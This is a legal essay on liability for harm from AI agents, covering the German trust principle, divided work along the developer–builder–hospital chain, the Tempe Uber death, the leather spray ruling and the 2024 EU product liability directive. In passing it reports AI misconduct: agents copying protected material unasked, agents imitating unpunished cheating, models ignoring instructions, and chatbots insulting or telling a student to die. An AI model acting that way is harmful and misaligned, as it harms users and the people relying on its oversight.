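Kızılırmak contrasts two incidents to show how hard it can be to explain a model's output. When Gemini told a student to die, the cause might have been poor training data, weak safeguards, a misread question or a gap in testing, and it was practically impossible to tell which. Grok's insults in July 2025 were easier to explain, because someone had just told the chatbot not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

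This opacity is less of an obstacle to proving that the *agent* caused a harm. The agent's records may show that it ordered the drug, and the leather spray case showed that German judges do not insist on a full scientific explanation. It is much harder to prove that a particular person's omission caused the agent to order the drug.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent sends out other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material without being told to. The user's general request seems too remote from the copying to make the user liable. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved and how each influenced the others. The graph would also record the agents' goals, what they could predict and which safeguards they had, as evidence of the human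 choices behind the agents.

Such a graph could help a court identify who made a decision, but it would not show whether a different decision would have prevented the harm. To test that, investigators can put the agent in the same situation thousands of times, with and without the missing safeguard, if the developer has kept the model and its records. This is impossible with human suspects. The tests might produce figures like the 4% and the 1%, but they would not show what would have happened to one particular patient, so even excellent evidence would not settle the dispute about the risk-increase theory.

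### What a programmer controls

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was allegedly streaming television on a phone. Accident investigators found failings by both the driver and Uber, but prosecutors dropped the case against the company and charged the driver. *Are Programmers in or out of Control* cites this as an example of a general tendency to focus on the users of autonomous vehicles and overlook the people who program them.

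Bo would hold programmers responsible for risks that they could understand and foresee, and that their job requires them to prevent as part of their "functional obligations". A badly designed algorithm that fails to recognise pedestrians normally meets both conditions. A breakdown in communication between cars may not, and a pedestrian who unforeseeably slips and falls into the road does not. Bo also tends to exclude wrongly labelled training data and confusing dashboards, because other people are responsible for them.

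Bo's account brings foreseeability into the test of causation, as some American rules do. Under the Model Penal Code, a negligent person has in principle caused a result if it was within the risk that person should have been aware of. This is close to Roxin's requirement that the forbidden risk produce the harm. Bo's reference to a programmer's job is closer to Jakobs's view, and it works well as long as somebody's job covers each danger.

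It works less well if a company divides the work so finely that nobody's job covers a particular danger. A programmer who sees that the training data are full of errors should not be able to ignore them because another team did the labelling. On Roxin's approach, that knowledge would count against the programmer. Bo's chapter also assumes that programmers do not yet know enough about the reliability of data and machine learning to have a duty to check it. That was a cautious assumption in 2024, and it is hard to defend for professional developers of agents at the end of 2026.

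## The trust principle and harm with many contributors

Hardly anyone builds an AI agent alone, so each contributor relies on the work of others. For example, a programmer may train a model on data that another team has labelled. German criminal law permits such reliance under the *trust principle* (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*), which allows a careful person to assume that others will do their part unless there are signs that they will not. Many German lawyers regard it as a form of permitted risk, because other people's mistakes remain a danger however careful one is.

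### From road traffic to operating theatres

German courts once expected drivers to allow for every mistake others might make. Kirschbaum (1980), in *Der Vertrauensschutz im deutschen Straßenverkehrsrecht*, calls this the "mistrust axiom" and dates its decline to the early 1930s. In 1954 the Federal Court of Justice (*Bundesgerichtshof*, or BGH) ruled that a driver with right of way may normally trust others to wait. According to Ingeborg Puppe's *Der Vertrauensgrundsatz* (Universität Bonn), such rules are needed because somebody may cut in front of a car at any moment, and drivers who had to allow for every such mistake could never set off.

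The principle has many exceptions. Drivers may not rely on children or visibly frail people, and they have to expect violations so common as to be typical. Kirschbaum studied decisions published between 1954 and 1978 and wondered whether a rule with so many exceptions deserved to be called a principle.

In 1979 the BGH applied the trust principle to surgery. An anaesthetist may normally rely on the diagnosis the surgeon passes on, since neither could work properly while checking everything the other did. Doctors' associations adopted the same idea in Berufsverband Deutscher Anästhesisten's *Vereinbarung über die Zusammenarbeit bei der operativen Patientenversorgung* (2002), under which orthopaedic surgeons and anaesthetists each carry out their own tasks independently and on their own responsibility.

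Bautista Pizarro (2017), in *Das erlaubte Vertrauen im Strafrecht*, traces the principle from there to manufacturers and building projects. She points out that it matters only to people who would otherwise have to make up for somebody else's mistake. A billing engineer with no duty to look at an agent's safety tests, for example, doesn't need to plead that she trusted the testers.

### When reliance is justified

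In March 2009 Cologne's city archive and two neighbouring buildings collapsed, killing two people. A consortium was digging a deep pit beside the buildings for an underground railway. One of its departments had built a concrete wall in the ground to keep water out, and another was removing the earth inside. A boulder had kept the first department from completely filling one of the wall's 57 panels, and years later water and soil burst through the gap. A trial court acquitted both departments' site managers. In BGH (2021), the judges overturned the acquittals, ordered a new trial and set out the rules for divided work.

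Colleagues of equal rank need not monitor each other, because that would defeat the purpose of dividing the work. Superiors must choose and instruct their subordinates carefully and at least spot-check their work, with stricter checks where the danger is greater. In either case, anyone with reason to doubt another person's reliability must look more closely and, if necessary, step in.

The manager responsible for the wall went on holiday while his crew was still struggling with the obstacle. When he came back, his stand-in told him everything was in order. He was entitled to believe this only if he had told the stand-in how closely the crew needed watching. About ten minutes at the pit would have been enough to see that the crew was digging on only one side of the panel.

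The other manager had seen a damaged joint, and 16 of the panels had leaked. Nobody had arranged a handover between the departments. The judges held that he should have read the records in the site office he shared with his colleague, which showed that too little concrete had gone into the panel. They said the trust principle protects justified trust, not "blind" hope.

People from different professions may rely on each other more, but they still have to react to what a layperson could see. BGH (2025) concerns an 18-year-old who was so afraid of dentists that he wanted all his teeth repaired under one general anaesthetic. The anaesthetist worked without an assistant, an ECG machine, a ventilator or a device for measuring exhaled carbon dioxide. After eight and a half hours the patient's oxygen level fell, and he died that evening. The trial court acquitted the dentist because dentists need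 not know what equipment an anaesthetist requires. The BGH overturned that acquittal too, because the trial court had ignored the extraordinary length of the operation. Anyone could see that the length made the equipment and an assistant more important, and the dentist had asked beforehand whether such a long operation was medically acceptable.

Courts also say that only people who are careful themselves may invoke the trust principle. Puppe thinks they sometimes misunderstand this condition. In one case, a woman drove out of a village at 85 km/h, where the limit was 50. Beyond the village sign, where her speed was legal, she killed an elderly man who had stepped into the road without looking. A Bavarian court held that she had lost the right to rely on him to take care because she had been speeding earlier. Puppe objects that breaking a rule does not stop people from invoking the principle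 in the future. The condition means that nobody may neglect a duty in the hope that someone else will prevent the harm. A developer who skips a safety test therefore cannot plead that it trusted its customers to find the fault, but an earlier careless release doesn't stop it from relying on them later.

Some duties exist to guard against other people's failures. A hotel owner who blocks the fire escape cannot excuse himself by saying he trusted people not to commit arson, because the escape has to be clear however a fire starts. Likewise, if an agent builder has to limit an agent's permissions in case the underlying model misbehaves, trusting the model's developer does not excuse failing to limit them.

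### Along the chain from developer to deployer

Suppose one company trained the model behind the pharmacy agent, a second company connected it to the ordering system, and a hospital used it.

The model developer may generally trust the agent builder to restrict the agent's access, because they are independent businesses and the developer cannot inspect every product that uses its model. But the developer must tell builders what its own tests revealed. A developer who knows that the model sometimes ignores instructions but doesn't tell builders is like the manager who went on holiday without briefing his stand-in. The developer also may not rely on builders to avoid the most common mistakes. If builders routinely give agents more access than the agents need, that is a typical violation, and a careful developer would supply the model with restrictive default settings.

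The builder may rely on the developer's test reports, but not blindly. Kızılırmak compares this to a carmaker that buys computer chips, which need not examine every chip as the manufacturer would but may not sell the car without any inspection. Similarly, according to *Vertrauen und Misstrauen in der horizontal arbeitsteiligen Medizin*, a doctor who covers for an absent colleague has to check whether the treatment is plausible. A builder should at least check whether the report covers the model version it uses and the kind of work the agent will do. It also has to test the model together with the systems the agent can access, since a model that is safe in conversation may not be safe with access to an ordering system. Kızılırmak likewise concludes about the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, which involved a camera from another supplier, that it was ultimately Tesla's job to test how the parts worked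 together.

The hospital is in the dentist's position. It does not have to know how to evaluate a language model, and it may trust both companies until something looks wrong. If the agent orders the wrong dose three times in a week, the hospital has to act, even if it does not know why the errors are happening. It must also tell the builder what only a hospital would know, for example that a third of its allergy records are incomplete.

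Kızılırmak would allow less reliance when a deployer downloads free software, because many volunteers contribute to it independently and nobody has divided the work among them. Kızılırmak suggests that whoever uses the finished system may have to review all of it. A hospital cannot review the billions of numbers that make up a model, but it can pay someone to test the agent, or use the agent for less dangerous work.

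### Reliance between people and machines

These rules concern people who rely on other people, and lawyers disagree about whether they also apply when one side is a machine. Kızılırmak divides the problem into three questions.

Eric Hilgendorf would allow people to rely on machines as long as there are no clear signs of a malfunction, such as a manufacturer's warning, media reports or odd behavior. People already rely on simpler devices in this way, as drivers do when they use their brakes without first inspecting them. Fateh-Moghadam objects that autonomous systems are unpredictable and not governed by reason, so they are sources of danger rather than partners one can rely on.

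Courts have so far been strict. In 2007 a Munich court held a driver liable for damage he caused while parking, although his parking sensor had given no warning. A Swiss driver who crashed his Tesla into vehicles at a roadworks site in 2016 blamed the car's Autopilot, but a court found him grossly negligent because he had not watched the road for at least 20 seconds.

A person who relies on a machine is relying on evidence that it works and on the people who made it. This answers Fateh-Moghadam's objection, because an unpredictable machine can still have a reliable record. But the record has to cover the task in question. A hospital whose agent has reordered bandages for a year without a mistake has learned little about how the agent handles allergies. People also tend to stop checking a machine that has usually been right, which psychologists call *automation bias*, so a good record makes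 the next mistake harder to catch.

**May developers design machines to rely on people?** When a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, a human driver with right of way may normally carry on. The question is whether a self-driving car may do the same. Hilgendorf argues that manufacturers must program for statistically frequent errors, such as slow reactions by startled drivers, but not for deliberate or self-harming acts. Kızılırmak would also have the car slow down for the waiting pedestrian, at least until people are used to such cars, reasoning that the trust principle spares human beings the impossible task of watching everyone at once, but a car with many sensors can watch the pedestrian and the rest of the road together.

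This argument is convincing, and it applies to agents that ask for permission. People who see dozens of requests a day will start clicking "yes" without reading them. Developers must plan for this kind of statistically frequent error, which is another reason to require approval only for irreversible steps. Kızılırmak warns, however, that such precautions should not excuse the person who was supposed to pay attention.

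When agents rely on each other, the legal question is whether one manufacturer may rely on another's system. Kızılırmak thinks a version of the trust principle could work for cars that communicate over a shared network. Cars outside the network would have to allow for foreseeable mistakes by others, but not for entirely atypical events.

The case for trust is weaker for agents that exchange messages in ordinary language. A car can report its speed in a fixed format, and other cars can compare the report with their own sensor readings. If one agent tells another that a backup is complete and the original files can be deleted, the second agent has to rely on the message or check the backup itself. Vaid's experiments, in which agents copied cheating that they had seen go unpunished, also suggest that one unreliable agent can make others unreliable. Developers who build agents to work in teams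 should therefore make them check any message that could lead to serious harm.

### When everyone relied on somebody else

The political theorist Dennis Thompson introduced the *problem of many hands* in 1980, in a discussion of moral responsibility in complex organisations. A standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that in the 1980s gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died. Software errors, poor design, weak testing and inadequate investigation all contributed, and nobody could single out one person to blame.

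The trust principle can make this worse. Suppose that three companies each provide a safeguard for an agent, and that each safeguard independently misses one dangerous action in ten. Together they miss one in a thousand. Now each company, counting on the other two, switches to a cheaper safeguard that misses half. Each believes that the three together will miss only

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005,

or one in 200, which may be acceptable. But all three have done the same, so the safeguards miss one dangerous action in eight. If courts allowed each company to assume that the others' safeguards were as good as before, they might acquit everyone. They could not convict the companies' staff as a group either, because German law does not recognise complicity in negligence.

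The Cologne rules prevent much of this. In complex or dangerous projects, people who divide the work must inform each other and coordinate. If they fail to do so and the others' work shows visible defects, they must check it as far as they reasonably can. The three companies should have told each other what their safeguards could catch, and none of them can use mere hope that things would go well as a defence.

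Leaving the division of work vague is no better. In 1999 a train on Wuppertal's suspension railway hit a metal clamp that workers had left on the track and fell into the river, killing five people. The workers had relied on colleagues who had come to help them. The BGH held in 2002 that the workers should have checked, because nobody had clearly divided the task. Kızılırmak concludes that the division of labour multiplies responsibility instead of reducing it, since several people may be liable for the same death.

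That leaves cases in which everyone took due care and informed the others, but their contributions still combined to cause harm. No one is guilty then, and it is hard to see why anyone should be. In other cases, somebody was careless but nobody can prove who. A company's records can show which programmer wrote a faulty line of code, but not which of a million training examples led a model to choose the wrong drug. Canato (2025), in *Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that holding individuals liable is therefore often unfeasible, and favours strict liability outside criminal law for violations of safety standards. This seems right where the proof is missing, but prosecutors should first find out whether the contributors had good reason to rely on each other.

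### The death in Tempe

Another danger is that prosecutors will charge whoever is easiest to identify. Critics often cite the 2018 crash in Tempe, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so they had in effect built a machine that relied on pedestrians to obey the rules. Uber's system also disabled the Volvo's own collision avoidance, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). The remaining safeguard was the safety driver, who was looking at her phone. An alert driver would have had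 two to four seconds to notice and avoid Herzberg (SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death*).

The NTSB voted 3–0 that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road. It said Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and failure to deal with their growing complacency contributed to the collision. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of the tests as contributing factors. The NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority (Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019)).

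Uber reached a settlement with relatives within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019 prosecutors announced that they saw no basis for charging the company. They charged only the driver, with negligent homicide, in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

### Is the human supervisor a scapegoat?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people tend to blame the nearest human operator when a complex system fails. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who had little control over what happened but takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

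Tempe seems to fit this description. Visual Expert, a website on human error, criticizes the NTSB for identifying serious failings at Uber and then ignoring them when it named the probable cause. This is somewhat unfair to the board, which tries to prevent future accidents and does not decide who is guilty, but the criticism applies better to the prosecutors.

But the driver was at fault. Uber employed her to watch the road, she had time to react, and she was distracted throughout the trip. The Swiss court would probably have convicted her as well. The justified complaint is that the investigation of her superiors led nowhere. Under the Cologne rules, superiors have to make spot checks, especially where lives are at stake, and Engadget reports that Uber failed to check whether its drivers were following procedure. Uber had also stopped sending a second person in each car. A German prosecutor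 would have had good reason to investigate the managers responsible, but would still have had to prove that proper checks would almost certainly have saved Herzberg.

Many human supervisors have far less control than this driver did. Suppose a hospital requires a pharmacist to approve everything its agent orders, and the agent places 600 orders an hour. She has six seconds for each, which is not enough to open the patient's allergy record. If she approves a fatal order, the guilt principle protects her, because she had no real chance to notice the mistake. *Are Programmers in or out of Control* likewise suggests that a badly designed interface could relieve a car's driver of criminal responsibility. The managers who set up the arrangement are in a worse position, because the BGH held in the Cologne case that the less freedom a subordinate has in carrying out a task, the more responsibility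 stays with the person who delegated it.

The rule against taking on tasks beyond one's abilities limits this defence. BGH (1997) applied the rule to a doctor who had agreed to stand in for a colleague on holiday. A pharmacist who realises on her first day that she cannot check the orders, but keeps approving them without telling anyone, might be at fault. If she reports the problem, her managers have a clear sign that the check does not work and can no longer plead that they relied on it.

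## Criminal product liability and duties after release

Managers who learn that a safeguard has failed must act, as must a board that learns its product is hurting people. Under *criminal product liability*, individuals in a company can be punished for injuries caused by its products. Germany's leading case, about a spray for leather shoes, shows what a developer may face if its agent proves dangerous only after release.

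### The leather spray case

In late autumn 1980, a German maker of shoe-care products began receiving reports that people had fallen ill after using its leather sprays. They coughed, shivered and struggled to breathe, and doctors usually found fluid in their lungs. Some needed intensive care, though most soon recovered completely.

According to the Bundesgerichtshof's *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990), the company did look for the cause. It examined returned cans and found no manufacturing faults. It reversed a recent increase in silicone oil, later left the oil out, and went back to an earlier supplier of resins, but the reports continued. In April 1981 it stopped selling some of the sprays, but resumed a few days later because its own laboratory had found nothing.

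On 12 May 1981 the directors held a special meeting about the injuries. The chief chemist told them that no test had shown the sprays to be toxic, so he saw no reason for a recall. He suggested hiring an outside institute and improving the warnings on the cans. The directors agreed unanimously and decided to consider a recall only if the new tests revealed a genuine defect or a demonstrable risk to consumers. More people fell ill, and the company recalled the sprays in September 1983, after the federal health authorities intervened.

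A court in Mainz convicted four managers of negligence for four injuries before the meeting, though not every manager was held responsible for all four injuries. It convicted them of dangerous bodily injury, an intentional offence, for 38 later injuries, because by then they knew enough to have accepted that more people would be hurt. Two directors of the parent company received suspended prison sentences of 18 months, the head of one sales subsidiary a suspended sentence of a year, and the head of the other a fine. The Bundesgerichtshof upheld these convictions with minor corrections but acquitted the chief chemist, whom the Mainz court had convicted of aiding the others.

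### A cause that nobody could explain

Nobody identified the harmful substance, so the defence argued that the prosecution had not proved causation. The Bundesgerichtshof rejected this argument, holding that a trial court may find that a product made people ill without knowing how, provided it can rule out the other plausible causes. The patients had fallen ill and recovered in strikingly similar ways, none of them had misused the spray, and animals exposed to sprays made to the same recipes had suffered comparable lung damage. It made no difference that the company had sold the products for years without such complaints, or that only a small fraction of users became ill.

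Some scholars object that judges are filling a gap in science with their own conviction. Armin Kaufmann made this argument in 1971 about thalidomide, the sedative (sold in Germany as Contergan) that caused severe birth defects. But a court that insisted on a scientific explanation would have had to wait decades to find that thalidomide caused the defects. Gless (2013) points out in *Strafrechtliche Produkthaftung* that the statistical link was clear within a few years of the drug's launch in 1957, while scientists could not explain the chemistry until 2010. In *BGH 2 StR 221/94* (1995), a case about wood preservatives, the Bundesgerichtshof went further. It held that a court may find that a substance contributed to harm even if scientists disagree about whether and how it does so, as long as the evidence as a whole leaves no doubt.

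This helps prosecutors when an AI system is opaque. Suppose the pharmacy agent picks the same dangerous substitute in several hospitals. Investigators can check whether the hospitals' records were correct, whether an intruder interfered, and whether the agent makes the same choice when they replay the situation, all without finding which of the model's billions of numbers are responsible. Kızılırmak reports the view that AI products are easier to isolate and troubleshoot than drugs and chemicals, and that their failures are easier to reproduce. But an agent's behavior is partly random, so it may choose correctly in 99 of 100 replays. Two failures that look alike may also have different causes.

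The prosecution can also prove causation much more easily if it charges the developer with failing to withdraw the agent. When a developer has skipped a test, it is often unclear whether the test would have saved the patient. But a can of spray that has been returned to the factory injures nobody, whatever is in it, and an agent that has been switched off orders no drugs. The judges in the leather spray case still required near certainty that a recall would have prevented each injury, and declined to adopt Roxin's risk-increase theory.

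### How a lawful release leads to a duty to act

Ten of the 38 later victims had used cans that the company made or sold after the meeting, so the directors had injured them by acting. The other 28 had used cans that were already in the shops, as had the victims in the four negligence cases. For these injuries, the court could blame the directors only for failing to act, and section 13 of the *Criminal Code* punishes an omission only if the person had a legal duty to prevent the harm.

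The Bundesgerichtshof derived this duty from the earlier sales. Anyone who puts a dangerous product on the market has to stop it from injuring people, even if selling it was not careless at the time. The directors could not rely on permitted risk. The court accepted that mass production of a sound product may occasionally result in a faulty item, and that the maker may then go unpunished, but there were too many injuries here for that explanation.

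A developer might argue that if releasing its agent was a permitted risk, it did nothing wrong and so has no earlier wrong to make good. The court partly blocked this argument by asking only whether the law disapproves of the danger, not whether the seller could have known of it. Gless and colleagues answer it more directly by basing the duty after release on *lawfully* exposing the public to a risk for profit. Their answer suits agents better, because otherwise the developers who had been most careful before release would be the only ones free to ignore reports of harm afterwards.

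Bernd Schünemann made a different objection, that producers control their goods only until the goods leave the factory and so should have no criminal duty to recall them. The court replied that the producer is still in the best position to act, because it receives the reports of harm and shops and customers will trust its judgment about the danger.

In Gless's account, a producer has to monitor its product from the day of release, but most further duties arise only when it recognises the danger or should have done so. She calls this a dormant duty to act. The producer of an agent would have these duties:

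- **Test.** It must test the agent before release, to a standard that depends on its use. Gless and Wohlers (2019), in *Strafrechtliche Verantwortlichkeit für «smarte» Produkte*, would let an online translation service learn largely on the job, but expect a car to meet set safety standards before anyone drives it.
- **Watch.** It must follow customers' complaints and look for dangers that nobody knew of at the time of release.
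- **Warn.** It must tell users about dangers that it discovers or has good reason to suspect.
- **Update.** It must repair the fault if it can. Kızılırmak notes that software makers can usually deliver a correction to all users quickly.
- **Recall.** It must take back or disable products already in use if milder measures are not enough.
- **Stop.** It must end sales if it cannot make the product safe.

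Official approval does not replace these duties, and the absence of warning signs does not always excuse a failure to test. In 1995 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld an importer's conviction for negligent homicide after a lifting platform killed a worker. He had not checked whether the platform worked properly, because nothing had suggested that it was faulty.

Gless and colleagues describe what a producer might have to do after releasing a self-driving car that occasionally malfunctions for unknown reasons. The producer has to look for the cause. If neither careless users nor outsiders are to blame, and reprogramming does not help, it has to take the car off the market. American law is less uniform. By 2016 more than thirty states recognised some duty after a sale, such as a duty to warn, but courts had repeatedly refused to make manufacturers update their products.

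### Each director's share of a joint decision

The parent company's four directors ran separate departments: chemistry, technology and purchasing, administration, and sales. A director normally answers mainly for his own department, but the injuries affected the whole company, so the Bundesgerichtshof held all four responsible for dealing with them. The heads of the two sales subsidiaries were responsible for their own brands, even though they reported to the parent's sales director.

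No director could order a recall alone, so each had to do only what was possible and reasonable to persuade the others. This seemed to give each director an excuse, because the others might have outvoted him and the customers would have been injured anyway.

For the injuries after the meeting, the court held each director responsible for what all of them had failed to do, because they had jointly decided not to recall the sprays. The heads of the subsidiaries shared that responsibility because they later approved the decision. There was no joint decision before the meeting, but the court held that each manager's inaction, combined with that of the others, was a cause of the earlier injuries. Otherwise, every board member could escape liability by pointing to colleagues who had also failed to act.

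That argument rests more on its consequences than on logic. If four people vote against a recall and three votes are enough to block it, changing any one vote would not change the result. Still, the outcome seems right, for the same reason that Puppe would not let a careless developer and a careless hospital use each other's carelessness as an excuse.

The leather spray ruling also gives dissenters in an AI company some protection. A safety director who presses for the withdrawal of a dangerous agent and loses the vote has done her duty if she used every reasonable means to secure it. Knowing that the chief executive always gets his way does not excuse her from speaking up. The court did not have to decide whether she must also alert the authorities, because none of the leather spray managers had proposed a recall.

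### What a developer can still do after release

How much a developer can do about a dangerous agent depends on who runs the model. A *hosted* model runs on computers the developer controls, and customers use it over the internet. Some developers instead publish their model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download and run a copy.

| Duty after release | Hosted model | Published weights |
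|---|---|---|
| Watch | Check logs across all customers | Collect public reports and messages from users |
| Warn | Write to every customer | Publish a notice that some users will never see |
| Update | Replace the model for everyone | Offer a corrected version that users may ignore |
| Recall | Withdraw the faulty version | Ask websites to remove the files and users to delete their copies |
| Stop | Switch the model off | Publish no more copies, while existing ones keep running |

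Weigend, in *Forms of Robot Liability*, cites Mihailis Diamantis's definition of control over an algorithm as the power to design it, modify it, override its decisions and shut it down. The developer of a hosted model has all these powers. A developer who publishes the weights designed the original model but can't modify the copies, override their decisions or shut them down.

A developer who compares logs from six hospitals may notice a pattern of odd substitutions that each hospital, having seen only one, would overlook. The same broad view justified the spray maker's duty to recall, and a court would probably expect the developer to use it. Automatic checks can flag suspicious actions without employees reading every conversation. But some customers forbid the developer to store their data, and the model developer may see only the text that passes through the model, not what happens in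 the pharmacy. It therefore needs a way for hospitals and agent builders to report problems.

After an incident report, the developer has to check the logs, try to reproduce the failure and ask whether other customers have seen it. One report does not always require a recall, but if patients could die, the developer should take a temporary precaution at once, such as requiring a pharmacist to confirm every substitution. The leather spray directors waited for proof of a defect, and the court held that they could not wait for an explanation or for the authorities to demand a recall.

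Printing better warnings on new cans was also not enough, because it didn't help people who had already bought the old ones. A developer makes a similar mistake if it repairs only the newest version of its agent, since many businesses stay on an older version so that their own products keep working.

Cost is a weak excuse when health is at stake. The court noted that leather sprays brought in only 6–8% of the company's turnover, and left open whether a firm must risk ruin to spare its customers a minor harm. A developer that depends on a single model for its income has more to lose, but that open question does not extend to a patient's death. A better argument against an immediate shutdown is that it could also endanger patients if the hospital no longer has the staff to order drugs by hand. The developer may then have to disable the dangerous function and leave the rest running.

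Reports also change what prosecutors can prove about intent. The leather spray managers were at first negligent, but within a few months they had conditional intent, although they were neglecting the same duty throughout. For agents, this change could decide whether there is a crime at all, because carelessly wiping a customer's records is no offence. If a developer keeps running its agent unchanged after ten reports of such losses, a court may conclude that it accepted that it would happen again. The court might also treat continuing the service as an act, like selling new cans after the meeting, so the prosecutor would not have to prove a special duty to intervene.

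In the leather spray case, the court had to be satisfied that a recall would have reached the shops in time and that the shops would have obeyed it. That was easy to believe, since a shop has little reason to keep selling a recalled spray. Once a model's weights are public, someone who has downloaded them may never hear of a recall, or may prefer the old version because it refuses fewer requests. A prosecutor could therefore rarely prove that a recall would have prevented the harm. This makes Schünemann's point about lost control much stronger for published weights than for spray cans.

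A developer that has published a model's weights still has to publish a warning, because large companies that run the model for their own customers would probably act on it. But its liability depends mostly on the decision to publish. A developer that knows it cannot correct a mistake later has to be more careful beforehand, for example by testing how easily users can strip out the model's safeguards. Publication lets outside researchers study the model and keeps users from depending on one company. These benefits may justify an ordinary risk. If the developer can foresee a grave risk, however, publishing the weights may be negligent even where hosting the same model would be permissible.

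### Should the company itself answer?

German law has only administrative fines for companies, so prosecutors could not charge the spray company with a crime. A company can be fined even if a senior manager culpably failed to prevent an employee's offence, and the fine can be very large. In 2018 Volkswagen paid €1 billion over its manipulated diesel engines, €5 million as a penalty and €995 million in forfeited profit. A bill to introduce tougher, partly criminal sanctions failed in 2021 because the governing parties could not agree on it.

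Switzerland does punish companies. Under article 102 of its criminal code, a company can be fined up to five million francs if somebody commits an offence in the course of its business and poor organisation makes it impossible to find out who did it. The rule is meant to address the problem of many hands. But both countries' rules require an offence by a human being, so neither applies if an agent does the harm and no employee has committed an offence.

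Weigend examines whether the law should extend corporate responsibility to harm caused by AI devices. He rejects treating a device like an employee whose guilt passes to the company, because a device has no guilt to pass on. He prefers to blame the company for its own defective organisation, for instance if it lets a device go on learning without supervision. He compares the company to a dog owner, who cannot predict everything the dog will do but can train and watch it. The company would be responsible only if it controlled the device and benefited from it, and if the prosecution showed that proper diligence could have avoided the harm.

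There are good arguments for a rule that fines the company itself. When a whole series of cars is defective, somebody must have made a mistake, but outsiders can seldom find out who, and the company is unlikely to help the police. The threat of a fine gives the company a reason to supervise its machines. Without such a rule, a firm might even escape corporate liability by replacing its employees with machines.

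Critics reply that a company has no conscience for blame to appeal to, and that shareholders, creditors and employees bear the fine although they did nothing wrong. They also object to punishing both the manager and the company for the same offence. Weigend himself worries that strict criminal liability would discourage useful technology, and mentions insurance as another way to compensate victims.

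The objection about shareholders would also apply to damages, because shareholders bear that cost too. A company's lack of a conscience is a reason not to call the fine a punishment, which is roughly the German position, but not a reason to abolish the fine. The worry about discouraging technology is serious if companies are liable regardless of fault, but much less so under Weigend's proposal, which requires at least negligence.

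That requirement also limits what the proposal can achieve. Weigend wants it to cover harm from a device's unforeseeable learning. But if nobody could have foreseen what the device would learn, it is hard to say what the company did wrong, unless letting the device learn at all was careless. The proposal would help mainly where a company was plainly careless and nobody can tell which employee was at fault.

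Weigend leaves it to legislators to decide which of several companies involved should be held responsible. The model developer, the agent builder and the hospital all have some control over the pharmacy agent and benefit from it. A sensible statute might start with the company that had received the reports of harm and could have switched the agent off.

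## Civil product liability in Europe and the United States

A family seeking compensation for a patient's death can sue the company without identifying the employee who made the mistake. The claim rests on *product liability*, a producer's civil duty to compensate people harmed by a defective product. This is a form of strict liability, so the family must show that the product was defective and caused the death, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union has rewritten its product liability rules to cover AI, effective 9 December 2026. American judges are still deciding whether an AI system is a product.

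### Software as a product

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), officially Directive 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The software's developer counts as its manufacturer. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the EU's 1985 product liability rules applied to software.

Information is still not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice does not make a newspaper defective. An Austrian newspaper column had told readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The pharmacy agent is different because it places the order itself. A chatbot that only recommends the wrong drug is a harder case. The better view is probably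 that software which composes a dangerous answer has malfunctioned, since its purpose is to compose answers, but a court could treat the recommendation as information.

Several companies can be liable for the same agent. The agent builder made the product and the model developer made a component of it, so the patient's family can sue either for the full amount, leaving the two firms to divide the cost between them. The model developer is not liable if the defect came from the builder's design or instructions. A company is also liable if it sells somebody else's agent under its own brand, or substantially modifies an agent and puts it back on the market. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can sue its importer or authorised representative. The hospital's careless record-keeping does not reduce what these companies owe the family, although carelessness by the patient might.

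The Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Volunteers who publish a tool are therefore not liable under it, but a company that builds the tool into its product is liable for the tool's defects. A company that publishes a model's weights for free is not automatically exempt, because free supply can still be commercial. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian communications specialist who builds his own software, also suspects in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the business context matters more than whether the software is free.

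The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and the first commercial use of such a product counts as putting it into service. Januschewsky may therefore be too optimistic in assuming that the tools he alone uses fall outside the law because he does not put them on the market. A hospital could likewise be liable as a manufacturer if it builds its own pharmacy agent, but not if it only buys one.

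### Which agents the new rules cover

According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, the Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules continue to govern products released before that date. Read literally, neither set of rules covers a product released on 9 December. Austria's draft law avoids this gap by covering products released after 8 December.

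Since developers release new models every few months, the new rules will soon govern most agents in use. An update can also bring an older agent under them if it is a "substantial modification", which makes the agent a new product. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the danger. A developer could therefore argue that it had foreseen the change and that its much more capable agent is still the old product. Courts should be sceptical of this argument if the risk assessment was broad enough to cover any change.

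A directive requires governments to pass national laws. In Germany, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a parliamentary vote for 8 October. Januschewsky reports that parliament passed the act that day and that it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. In Austria, consultation on a ministry draft ended on 12 November, and by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

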